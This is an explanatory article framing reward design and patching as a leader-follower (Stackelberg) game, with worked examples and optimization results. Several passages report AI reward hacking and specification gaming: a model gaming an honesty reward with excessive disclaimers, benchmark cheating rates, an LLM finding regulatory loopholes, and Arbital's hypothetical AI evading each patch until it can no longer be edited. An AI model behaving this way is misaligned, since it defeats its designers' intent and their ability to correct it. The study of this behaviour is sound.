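# Reward and Penalty Design for AI as a Leader-Follower (Stackelberg) Game

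## Patching a reward, and why the order of moves matters

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. A designer writes a reward, which is a rule that assigns a number to each thing that happens. The learning system, called the agent, tries many ways of acting, and training strengthens the ones that score well. When the agent picks up a habit the designer dislikes, she can subtract points for it, which is called a penalty. A patch is a penalty or restriction that she adds after seeing the bad behaviour.

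The designer moves first, and the agent responds to the reward she wrote. Game theorists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed one in 1934. Optimization theorists study the same structure as bilevel programming. Both theories are relevant to an old worry in AI safety, that patching a reward often moves the bad behaviour somewhere nearby without ending it.

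### Reward, policy and return

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the agent's available actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each such transition, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A policy's return is the total reward the agent collects by following it, with a reward that arrives *t* steps from now multiplied by γ to the power *t*. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

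Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a small example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A corridor has a left, a middle and a right cell. Each step the agent attempts succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, all other moves give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let V be the expected return from the middle cell for an agent that always heads right. A failed step leaves the agent in the middle cell and discounts its return by γ, so V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.976. The same calculation for the left cell gives about 0.857. No policy has a higher expected return than always heading right, so that policy is the best response to this reward.

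Suppose the designer wants faster learning and adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step from the left cell to the middle one, to reward progress. From the left cell, heading straight for the right cell is now worth 1.34, but stepping back and forth between the left and middle cells forever has an expected value of 2.13. The best response to the new reward therefore never reaches the end of the corridor. Any bonus above about 0.26 has this effect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) illustrates the same kind of loophole with an agent that moves in circles to collect reward for progress. In the corridor, subtracting 0.5 for every step back from the middle to the left makes heading right the best response again. This patch works because, with only three cells, the agent has to step back to the left cell to collect the bonus again.

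### Reward hacking

The agent trains on a proxy reward, which can differ from the designer's utility, meaning how good an outcome is for her. She may be unable to write that utility down. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as a change of policy that raises the expected return under the proxy reward and lowers it under the intended reward. In the corridor with the bonus, switching from heading right to shuttling raises the proxy return from 1.34 to 2.13 and cuts the intended return from 0.857 to zero.

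Skalse and colleagues had proposed a broader definition in 2022, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the intended reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that training on a hackable proxy may still lead to a policy that serves the designer well. Whether it does depends on which policy the agent ends up with, and the leader-follower model assumes that this policy is a best response.

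*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* objects that the word "hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed function. The objection fits the leader-follower model, in which the follower is supposed to optimize the reward it is given. The term "reward hacking" also covers two different problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward as written, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A model in which the designer sets the reward before the agent acts describes gaming more directly than tampering.

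Developers have long known about the problem. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent whose misspecified reward led it to prioritize reward signals over other measures of success. Developers still lose work to the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts how the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026, after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer and collecting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn the same habits again.

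In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. In one, for instance, a file held the coordinates of a photograph that the agent was supposed to locate by eye. Finished models cheated at overall rates ranging from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Cawley (December 2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such tests measure habits that agents keep after training, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent responds to one particular reward.

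### The nearest unblocked strategy

The usual source for the argument against patching is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about aligning advanced AI. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first the system tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, its highest-scoring plan becomes giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of −100 for that. The next plan uses cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and the system starts researching a drug that is not on it. Broader penalties lead to plans in which a separate machine administers the drug, then paid humans, then an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. After one more patch, the system goes back to helping with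 the garbage and all seems well. It then becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and finds that it can alter human brains directly.

In round *i*, the system has a utility function Uᵢ, which serves as the proxy reward, and Xᵢ is the best policy it can attain under Uᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it, giving Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. For a while the best policy under Uᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable. Then the set of available policies grows, and the new optimum Xᵢ₊₁ is very similar to Xᵢ, changed just enough to avoid Pᵢ. This policy is the nearest unblocked strategy. It tends to be close to Xᵢ because whatever made Xᵢ score highest is likely to make similar policies score well too.

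In this version, the result depends largely on the agent becoming more capable. The LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gets the same result without that growth. A cleaning robot rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when she forbids that too, it breaks a red one. The robot is no more capable than before, but rushing still earns it more reward, and each patch rules out only one of the accidents that rushing causes.

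Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect the pattern. First, there must be a search for options that meet some criterion, so that when a penalty removes one option, the search can find a similar one that also meets it. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can be certain of having described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden option. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that a ban on the centre square is complete. The corridor is not rich either, but a ban on heroin leaves a vast range of other chemicals. Third, the designer must lack a complete specification of value for the domain. Chess is too rich for any human to list the good moves, but a chess program has an exact test for a won position, so nobody has to patch its play one bad move at a time.

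The last condition depends on the claim that short words for human values stand for very complicated sets. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has no simple boundary. If a designer could convey everything she means by "low-value", the single instruction to avoid low-value outcomes would replace every patch. Since she can't, Arbital recommends limiting an AI to approved strategies rather than allowing every conceivable strategy that isn't on a blacklist. The vase post instead suggests treating the patches as examples and having the agent learn the general rule behind them. The post leaves open whether an agent would learn that rule or learn to manipulate the human.

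Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital that nobody sensible would build the kind of system the argument defeats. He thought a system that maximises something minus an ad hoc penalty seemed "totally doomed", and he expected researchers to look for other designs. Yudkowsky thought they might really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space at all. What people build has, to some degree, gone against Christiano's expectation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found that most rewards for self-driving research seemed to come from trial and error, with designers retuning them when a loophole appeared. Anthropic's honesty reward was also a term added to steer one behaviour.

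There is some evidence that neighbouring exploits do appear after a patch. A comment on the vase post describes Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules made players hold some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. From 1982 the organisers made the swap slower. According to Lenat, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

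Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this loop of exploits and patches in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a language model to write plans that score well under simulated regulations, including versions of real regulations with the later fixes removed. After each round, the system turned every successful exploit into a written patch, and any plan that violated a patch earned zero. Across 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that institutions later closed. In five settings, the researchers trained the model for 100 rounds. Scores peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes, and its later plans often reused an old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patch against it.

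The team also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors of up to 20. This delayed the first exploit but barely changed the share of loopholes the model found, perhaps because a heavier penalty does not deter behaviour it does not name. The experiment's conditions favour the argument, though. Language models did the simulating and the judging, many patches addressed only the surface of an exploit, and the training reward gave a bonus to any plan that beat the best score so far, which pushes the search towards new exploits. Liu and colleagues interpret the failure of their defences narrowly.

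### Who moves first

Stackelberg showed that the order of moves alone can change the outcome of a game. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) presents his example, in which two companies make the same good at a cost of c per unit. They choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price is p₀ − α(q₁ + q₂), where p₀ is larger than c and α measures how fast the price falls as supply rises. In the version that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, the companies choose at the same time. Each company's best response to its rival's quantity q is (p₀ − c − αq)/2α, or zero if that is negative. The two choices are best responses to each other only when both companies produce (p₀ − c)/3α.

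In Stackelberg's model, one company, the leader, chooses its quantity first, knowing the other's best-response formula. Substituting that formula into the leader's profit gives (p₀ − c)q₁/2 − αq₁²/2, which is largest at q₁ = (p₀ − c)/(2α). The follower then produces half as much.

| | Leader's quantity | Follower's quantity | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
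| Leader chooses first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Quantities scale with (p₀ − c)/α and profits with (p₀ − c)²/α. With p₀ − c = 12 and α = 1, the companies earn 16 each when they move together, while the leader earns 18 and the follower 9 when one moves first. The follower uses the same formula in both cases. The leader gains by working out the follower's response beforehand and then sticking to its own choice. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting its output from 6 to 4.5, but a follower that expected this cut would produce more than 3.

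The leader's task is, in general, a bilevel program, which is an optimization problem with a second optimization problem among its constraints. The leader chooses the best x, given that the follower will then choose their own best response to x. Salas remarks that we can read this as the leader's own problem plus a model of the follower, rather than as a game. That reading suits reward design, since the agent need not know that a designer exists.

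The designer moves first because training cannot start without a reward. She fixes the reward, and training then searches for a policy that scores highly on it. If she edits the reward partway through, she starts another round in the same order. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the reward function as the designer's commitment and the agent's optimal policy as the follower's best response. In this framing, reward hacking is a best response to a badly written reward.

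In Stackelberg's model, the leading company works out the follower's response before it chooses. A designer who patches a reward is also the leader, but she doesn't work out the response in advance. The programmers in the happiness story, for example, write each penalty against the plan they have just seen, without working out which plan will score highest next. Analysing patching as a leader-follower game might show that enough patches eventually produce the behaviour the designer wants, or that she has to anticipate the next best response when she chooses each penalty. Either conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that a trained system behaves like a follower.

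## The game written out: players, moves and payoffs

Reward design has one leader, one follower and one move each. The designer picks a change x to the agent's reward, the agent picks a policy π, and the designer ends up with the utility U(π). Her problem is a bilevel program:

choose x from X to maximise U(π),

where π is a policy that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + x(sₜ, aₜ)].

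The top line is the designer's problem. U stands for what she cares about, whereas Arbital's Uᵢ stood for the score that the AI maximises. The change x assigns a number to each state s and action a, so a positive entry is a bonus and a negative entry is a penalty. X is the set of changes open to her, which may be limited by her budget for bonuses or by sensors that detect only some kinds of behaviour.

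The lower line is the agent's problem, which constrains hers. Here r is the reward the agent would have without her change, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor. She controls x and has to accept whichever π results from it. When she patches an existing reward, r is the proxy reward already in place and x is the patch.

In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) write the program with the agent's reward as r + x and apply it to computer security. A defender places decoy machines on a network and chooses how valuable each one looks to an attacker. The attacker is the follower, r is what the real machines are worth to him, and the defender's utility counts the attacker's visits to decoys. The program does not require the follower to share the leader's aims.

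### Cleaning and three hacks

Suppose a cleaning robot can clean properly or use one of three hacks, B, C and D. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) recounts one possible hack, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again. The robot chooses once, so its return is the reward for that choice.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | Designer's utility | Penalty that brings it level with cleaning |
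|---|---|---|---|
| Proper cleaning | 6 | 10 | – |
| Hack B | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Hack C | 9 | −5 | 3 |
| Hack D | 8 | −8 | 2 |

With no penalties, the robot picks B and the designer gets −5 instead of the 10 available. If the designer can subtract any amount from the reward for each hack, she can make proper cleaning the robot's only best response by setting penalties above 4 on B, above 3 on C and above 2 on D. Each hack then earns the robot less than the 6 it gets for proper cleaning. Her utility is then 10, and no other choice of x could improve on it.

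Hack D harms the designer most but needs the smallest penalty, because a penalty only has to cancel the hack's advantage in proxy reward, and the robot doesn't consider the harm to her. She also has to penalize every hack that earns more proxy reward than cleaning, since the robot would switch to C if she penalized only B. A single bonus above 4 for proper cleaning would work as well as the three penalties, provided she can tell proper cleaning from the hacks.

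The answer depends on X. If she could subtract at most 3.5 from any behaviour, the robot would still get 6.5 from B, and no set of penalties would get it to clean. Her best possible payoff would then be −5.

### Counting visits

The robot above picks from a list of four. In a task with many steps, the return is a complicated function of the policy, because a change in what the agent does in one state alters how often it reaches all the others. Wu and colleagues use a standard change of variables that removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure m(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step *t* counting as γ to the power *t*. The agent's return is then the sum over all states and actions of

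m(s, a) × [r(s, a) + x(s, a)].

If the designer's utility also adds up a score u(s, a) for each visit, that utility equals the sum of m(s, a) × u(s, a). For a fixed x, both payoffs are then linear in m.

The agent can't choose m freely, because it has to arrive in a state before it can act there. For every state s, m must satisfy

Σₐ m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) m(s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The left side counts visits to s. On the right, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts arrivals from elsewhere, with P(s | s′, a′) the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Any m that has no negative entries and satisfies these equations corresponds to at least one policy. To recover the policy, divide m(s, a) by the total visits to s. In states that the agent never reaches, any action will do, so several policies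 can share one occupancy measure.

In the corridor with the progress bonus, counting a policy's visits to each cell once is enough to calculate its return under any bonus or penalty. Suppose the agent starts in the left cell. If it always heads right, its discounted visits are 1.22 to the left cell and 1.07 to the middle one. Each attempt from the middle succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns 1, so the return is 0.8 × 1.07 = 0.857, which matches the direct calculation. If the agent shuttles between the two cells, it makes 5.32 discounted visits to the left cell and 4.68 to the middle. A bonus of b for each step from left to middle therefore adds 0.98b to the return from heading right and 4.26b to the return from shuttling. Shuttling has the higher return when 4.26b exceeds 0.857 + 0.98b, which gives the threshold of 0.26 for b.

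The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, so a linear function of them always reaches its maximum at a corner. As the designer gradually changes x, the best response usually stays at one corner and then jumps to another. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.26 gives the designer the full 0.857 of intended return, but a bonus of 0.27 gives her nothing. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, point out that such jumps make the usual tools of bilevel optimization fail, since two almost identical bonuses can leave the designer with very different utilities.

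### Three kinds of follower

Researchers use the program for agents that differ in where their reward comes from. In the oldest version, the agent has its own reward and a designer can offer it extra. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, describe a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars and a student who may be careless with homework. The teacher can add rewards to states but can't force any action. Zhang and Parkes cap both the reward on each state and the total that the student can expect to collect by behaving as the teacher wants. They also rule out punishments, so every entry of x is zero or more.

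Ben-Porat and colleagues give the example of a navigation app whose operator wants users to explore quiet roads or drive past advertisers. They cap the sum of all the bonuses offered, whether or not the agent collects them. In their first example, the agent chooses among paths through a small graph. The agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the designer, another is worth 7 and 3.5, and the designer's favourite is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the designer can add a bonus of 1 to the second path, which then ties with the agent's favourite. If the agent breaks the tie in her favour, she gets 3.5. A budget of 2 would be enough to do the same with her favourite path.

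Most machine learning fits a simpler version, in which r is zero and x is the agent's entire reward. The leader's variable determines the follower's whole reward function in both *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) and *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A spending limit makes little difference here, because multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best response unchanged. The designer is limited instead by which behaviours her reward can distinguish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accordingly include the set of available proxy rewards in their definition of a reward design problem, along with the true reward, a model of the world and a model of how the agent responds to a given proxy.

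In the third version, the agent receives a penalty for moving away from a base policy, which is often a pretrained language model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from those of the base policy. This regularised agent has exactly one best response. For a single choice, the best response multiplies each option's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

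This changes the cleaning example. Suppose the base policy picks each of the four behaviours equally often, and β is 1. Penalties of 4.1, 3.1 and 2.1 leave every hack at 5.9, just below cleaning's 6. An exact maximiser would always clean, but the regularised robot cleans only 27% of the time, and the designer's expected utility is −1.7. Penalties of 10 on each hack raise the cleaning rate to 99.6% and her expected utility to 9.94. A regularised agent's behaviour therefore changes smoothly as penalties grow, and keeps changing after they pass the threshold.

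### When the policy moves first

Some work on language models reverses the order of the players. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions become the reward. Developers often repeat the process, retraining the reward model on outputs from the latest version of the model being trained, called the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. The leader's problem is to find the policy that scores highest under the reward model after the reward model has been fitted to that policy's outputs. The designer's utility enters only through the human judgments that the reward model learns to predict, and is not the objective of either player.

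A policy that led in this sense would account for how its outputs change the reward model that later scores it. Gauthier and colleagues show that this adds a term to the policy's gradient, the direction in which training pushes it. Ordinary training leaves that term out. In their analysis, the policy without it exploits places where the reward model overrates its outputs, and retraining the reward model on those outputs can reinforce the errors. They call this alignment collapse, and they prevented it in small simulations and in a language model with about a billion parameters by restoring an approximation of the missing term.

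The order of play depends largely on which player finishes adapting while the other stays fixed, because that player is the follower. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the reward model trains almost to completion between policy updates, so the policy leads. In ordinary reward design, the agent adapts to a fixed reward, so the designer leads.

In what control theorists call a "reverse Stackelberg" game, the leader still moves first, but instead of a single action it announces a rule that depends on the follower's response (*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, 2026). A reward function is arguably a rule of this kind, because it fixes in advance what the agent will earn for each thing it might do.

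### Why not hand over the utility?

One objection is that a designer who knows U well enough to solve the program doesn't need it. She could give the cleaning robot a reward of 10 for cleaning, −5 for B or C and −8 for D, and it would clean properly. In general, suppose U is the sum of a known score u(s, a) over visits, and X contains the change x = u − r. That change gives the agent the designer's own objective, so an exact best response gives her the highest utility that any policy could.

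The objection is correct under those conditions, so the program is interesting only where at least one of them fails. For example, the designer's utility may not be a sum of scores. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms, and the designer judges it by how long it spends in whichever room it visits less. Ignoring travel time, she prefers that it split its time evenly. If the reward is higher in one room, the robot stays there. If the reward is the same in both, every split is equally good for the robot, so no fixed reward per room makes the even split its only best choice. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method that learns a reward for training the agent when the designer's objective is a measure of overall performance that need not be a sum of rewards.

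The right reward may also lie outside X. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, who builds a robot that recognises grass, dirt and its target. She wants it to avoid lava, but in one set of their experiments her reward has no feature that detects lava, so she can't express that preference. When the agent has its own reward, x = u − r may exceed the budget or require penalties that the designer can't impose.

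A designer who can write down her exact utility may still do better by giving a limited agent a different reward. Singh, Sorg and colleagues developed this idea as the optimal reward problem, which is to find the reward that produces the highest utility when a particular agent learns from it in a particular environment. Singh, Lewis and colleagues introduced the framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with evolution as the designer and evolutionary success as the utility. The top line of the bilevel program stays the same, but in the bottom line π becomes the policy this agent actually arrives at, which may not be the best one.

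Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on simulated birds that look for worms in a small grid with three corridors. The designer's utility is the number of worms eaten. In one experiment the bird can see a worm only when standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. They searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and for doing things the bird had not done recently.

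| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on the designer's own reward | 0.009 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 115.3 |

The bird rewarded with the designer's exact utility did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave recent novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, although the designer doesn't value novelty.

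Another experiment used a penalty in the same way. The grid had a dark room in which the bird couldn't tell two cells apart, so its predictions there were wrong. When trained on the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward included a heavy penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions failed. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, up from 14 and close to the best achievable. The designer didn't mind the bird entering the dark room, and the penalty helped only because the bird predicted badly there.

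When Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, the special reward helped at intermediate depths but made no difference once the bird could plan 8 steps ahead, the most the task ever required. They conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. They used tiny worlds and found each reward by trying many candidates in simulation, so the experiments don't show how to find such a reward for a large system.

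Limited training time has a similar effect. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that when the designer is judged on the policy that a finite training run returns, the choice of x can improve the result even if it leaves the exact optimum unchanged. The designer added the corridor bonus to speed up learning in this way. She also has a reason to depart from her true utility when the agent is regularised. If the base policy rarely does what she wants, she can gain by exaggerating her preferences, as *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows for language models.

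Finally, the designer may not know how to write U down. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account, she chooses a proxy that works in the settings she has thought of, and the agent should treat that proxy as evidence about what she wants. U still defines how well she has done, but she can't calculate the solution to the program.

### What the program assumes

The program assumes that the designer commits to a reward and that the agent adapts to r + x as it stands, without considering what she will do next. Zhang and Parkes state that their agent plans on the current incentives and does not reason about later ones, though a student who expected more gold stars for a poor start might start poorly on purpose. Garrido-Merchán points out that a leader whose commitment the follower can't observe isn't really a leader. A learning agent may not see x directly, as Zeng and colleagues allow, but it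 can still learn from the scores it receives. Patching the reward fits the commitment assumption within each round of training, provided the agent isn't trying to influence the next patch.

The designer must also know the agent's objective. Suppose she believes that hack B gives the robot a reward of 10 and sets a penalty of 4.1, but the true reward is 10.2. B then gives the robot 6.1 after the penalty, so it chooses B over cleaning. Her error of 0.2 cuts her utility from 10 to −5. Zhang and Parkes describe a procedure for a teacher who doesn't know the student's reward. The teacher guesses it, offers the incentives that would be best if the guess were right, and watches what the student does. An unexpected response rules out the guess and others like it. They prove that the process ends after a limited number of rounds, and in tests with up to 20 states and 5 actions it took only a few.

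The last assumption is that the agent finds an exact best response, which Sorg's birds didn't. Wu and colleagues also consider followers that may choose any policy whose return is within a small amount of the best. With penalties of 4.1, 3.1 and 2.1, a robot that tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 might choose any of the four actions on the list. Penalties of 10 put cleaning 6 points ahead of the nearest hack, so small mistakes no longer matter. But a designer can leave that margin only if X allows penalties that large.

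## Ties between policies, and when a best reward exists

The bilevel program assumes that the agent ends up with a policy that maximises its return, but it doesn't specify which one when several tie. Suppose the designer puts penalties of exactly 4, 3 and 2 on the cleaning robot's hacks B, C and D. Cleaning and all three hacks then earn the robot 6, but the designer gets 10 if the robot cleans and −8 if it picks hack D.

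Theorists therefore assign two values to every reward change x. The optimistic value is the designer's utility if the agent chooses the best response to x that she likes most. The pessimistic value is her utility if it chooses the one she likes least. For the penalties above, the two values are 10 and −8. An optimistic (or strong) solution is an x that maximizes the optimistic value, and a pessimistic (or weak) solution is one that maximizes the pessimistic value.

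The optimistic and pessimistic solutions can be opposite choices. Suppose the three penalties may add up to at most 9. Penalties of 4, 3 and 2 use the whole budget and have an optimistic value of 10, so they are the optimistic solution. Any penalties that make cleaning the robot's only best response add up to more than 9, so within the budget at least one hack is always a best response, and her worst case is −5 or lower. She can secure −5 by doing nothing, so that is her best pessimistic value. The optimistic solution has a worst case of −8. With a budget of 9.03 she could set penalties of 4.01, 3.01 and 2.01 and be sure of 10.

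Salas describes the optimistic approach as treating the follower as a collaborator and the pessimistic approach as treating it as an adversary. Benchouk, Nachi and Zemkoho (2021), in *Scholtes relaxation method for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, consider the pessimistic version more realistic because it does not rely on the players cooperating. Optimization researchers have studied the optimistic version more, largely because it is easier to handle. A trained agent presumably does not break ties to help or harm the designer, and which of two equally good policies it learns may depend on where training started and on chance. The designer can then treat the pessimistic value as guaranteed and the optimistic value as possible.

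### Why ties are the normal case

If rewards were chosen at random, two policies would almost never have exactly the same return. But a designer who wants the smallest change that works will stop exactly where the agent becomes indifferent. If hack B earned strictly less than cleaning, she could reduce B's penalty slightly and cleaning would still be a best response. Similarly, Ben-Porat and colleagues' navigation operator spent just enough to make a second path as good for the agent as its favourite.

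Wu and colleagues explain this geometrically. For each policy, the reward changes that make it a best response form a region with flat sides. Neighbouring regions share a boundary, where their policies tie. Any preference for smaller changes leads the designer to choose a point on a boundary. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) likewise consider it more common for a follower to have several optimal replies than just one in bilevel problems generally.

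A designer can also end up at or very near a tie without being short of budget. Wu and colleagues tested this in three simulated versions of their decoy problem, giving the defender a budget of 4 units. They first ran a standard solver, which assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. They then calculated the defender's worst case when the attacker might choose any policy within a tiny distance of the best, and shrank that distance towards zero. On a six-by-six grid, the solver predicted 0.433 for the defender, but the worst case settled at about 0.398. On a network attack graph, it predicted 0.655, but the worst case was 0.248. On a ten-by-ten grid, the two figures were almost identical. In both problems with a gap, the solver left part of the budget unused, so the budget did not prevent the defender from avoiding the tie.

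### Three small grids

Three of Wu and colleagues' examples show the difference between ties caused by a tight budget and ties that no budget can remove. In each, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid, and the designer can add reward to one square.

In the first grid, obstacles leave the agent two sensible routes, one to an exit with a reward of 3 and the other to an exit with a reward of 2. The designer can add a bonus of up to 1 to a square on the way to the second exit, and she earns 1 if the agent passes through that square. If the bonus is below 1, the agent takes the first route and she earns nothing. If it is exactly 1, both routes give the agent 3. Her best value is therefore 1 if the agent breaks ties in her favour (the optimistic case) and 0 if it breaks them against her (the pessimistic case). The traditional remedy, which Wu and colleagues call a folklore solution, is to change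 the leader's choice slightly so that the follower has only one best response. Here that would require a bonus above 1, which exceeds the budget.

The second grid has one fewer obstacle, so two routes pass through the bonus square and two lead to the higher-reward exit. The two routes in each pair give the agent the same reward whatever the bonus is, so no bonus leaves the agent with a unique best response. A designer who kept adjusting the bonus to remove the tie would therefore never succeed. The tie within a pair doesn't harm her, though. If her budget allowed a bonus above 1, such as 1.1, both of the agent's best routes would pass through the bonus square.

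In the third grid, neither exit gives a reward. The designer gets 1 if the agent passes through a particular square, but she can place a reward only on a different one. Two routes lead to the rewarded square, and only one goes through the square she cares about. Every positive bonus leaves the agent indifferent between these routes, so the optimistic value is 1, the pessimistic value is 0, and a larger budget would change neither. A designer faces this kind of tie whenever she cares about something that her reward cannot depend on, as Alice did when her reward had no feature for lava.

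### When an optimistic solution exists

A problem may also have no best x, because every choice can be improved a little. Salas proves that an optimistic solution exists under four conditions. The set X of the leader's choices must be compact, which means that X is bounded and includes its boundary when each choice is a finite list of numbers. The follower's objective must be continuous. The leader's cost must never jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of outcomes. The follower's available options must form a nonempty compact set that changes continuously with x.

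When there are finitely many states and actions, reward design automatically meets the conditions on the follower. The agent chooses from a set of occupancy measures that does not depend on the reward. This set is bounded because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). The return is continuous because it is a sum of products of visits and rewards.

The proof uses the set of all pairs (x, m) in which m is a best response to x. Both x and m lie in compact sets, so any sequence of these pairs has a subsequence that converges to some limit (x\*, m\*). If m\* were not a best response to x\*, some other policy would do strictly better under x\*. By continuity, that policy would also do better than m under x for pairs close enough to the limit, which is impossible because each such m is a best response to its x. The limit is therefore in the set, so the set is compact, and the designer's continuous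 utility reaches its maximum on it. The argument works for the optimistic designer because she may pick any pair in the set.

Som and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without continuity. The leader picks x and the follower picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the leader's cost is x − y. When x is positive, the follower wants y as large as possible and picks 1, so the leader's cost is x − 1, which is greater than −1. When x is 0, the follower minimises y rounded down to a whole number, so any y below 1 is optimal but 1 is not. The leader's cost can then get arbitrarily close to −1 but never equal it. The problem arises because rounding makes the follower's objective jump.

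### No smallest penalty

The same four conditions do not guarantee a pessimistic solution. In Salas's counterexample, the leader chooses any number x and the follower chooses y between 0 and 1. The leader minimises |x| + y and the follower minimises −xy.

In reward design, y is how much of some unwanted behaviour the agent engages in, and x is the reward it gets per unit, so a negative x is a penalty. Apart from x, the agent is indifferent to the behaviour. The designer wants less of the behaviour, and she also wants to keep the bonus or penalty small.

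If x is positive, the agent picks y = 1 and the designer's cost is x + 1. If x is negative, the agent picks y = 0 and her cost is |x|. If x is 0, the agent is indifferent, and her cost may be anything from 0 to 1. An optimistic designer expects the agent to pick y = 0 when indifferent, so she sets x = 0 and expects a cost of 0. A pessimistic designer can't leave x at 0, because the agent might pick y = 1. Any penalty (a negative x), however small, makes the agent pick y = 0, but halving that penalty would also work and would halve her cost. Since there is no smallest penalty, the problem has no pessimistic solution.

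The proof from the optimistic case fails at the limit. The penalties 0.01, 0.001 and so on approach 0, where full misbehaviour becomes a best response although it was not one for any penalty in the sequence. To rule this out, every best response to x must be the limit of best responses to nearby rewards, a condition called lower semicontinuity of the response map. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) lists it among the conditions that guarantee a pessimistic solution. The condition is demanding, and *R-regularity of set-valued mappings* (Mehlitz and Minchenko, 2020) notes that properties of this sort are often hard to verify.

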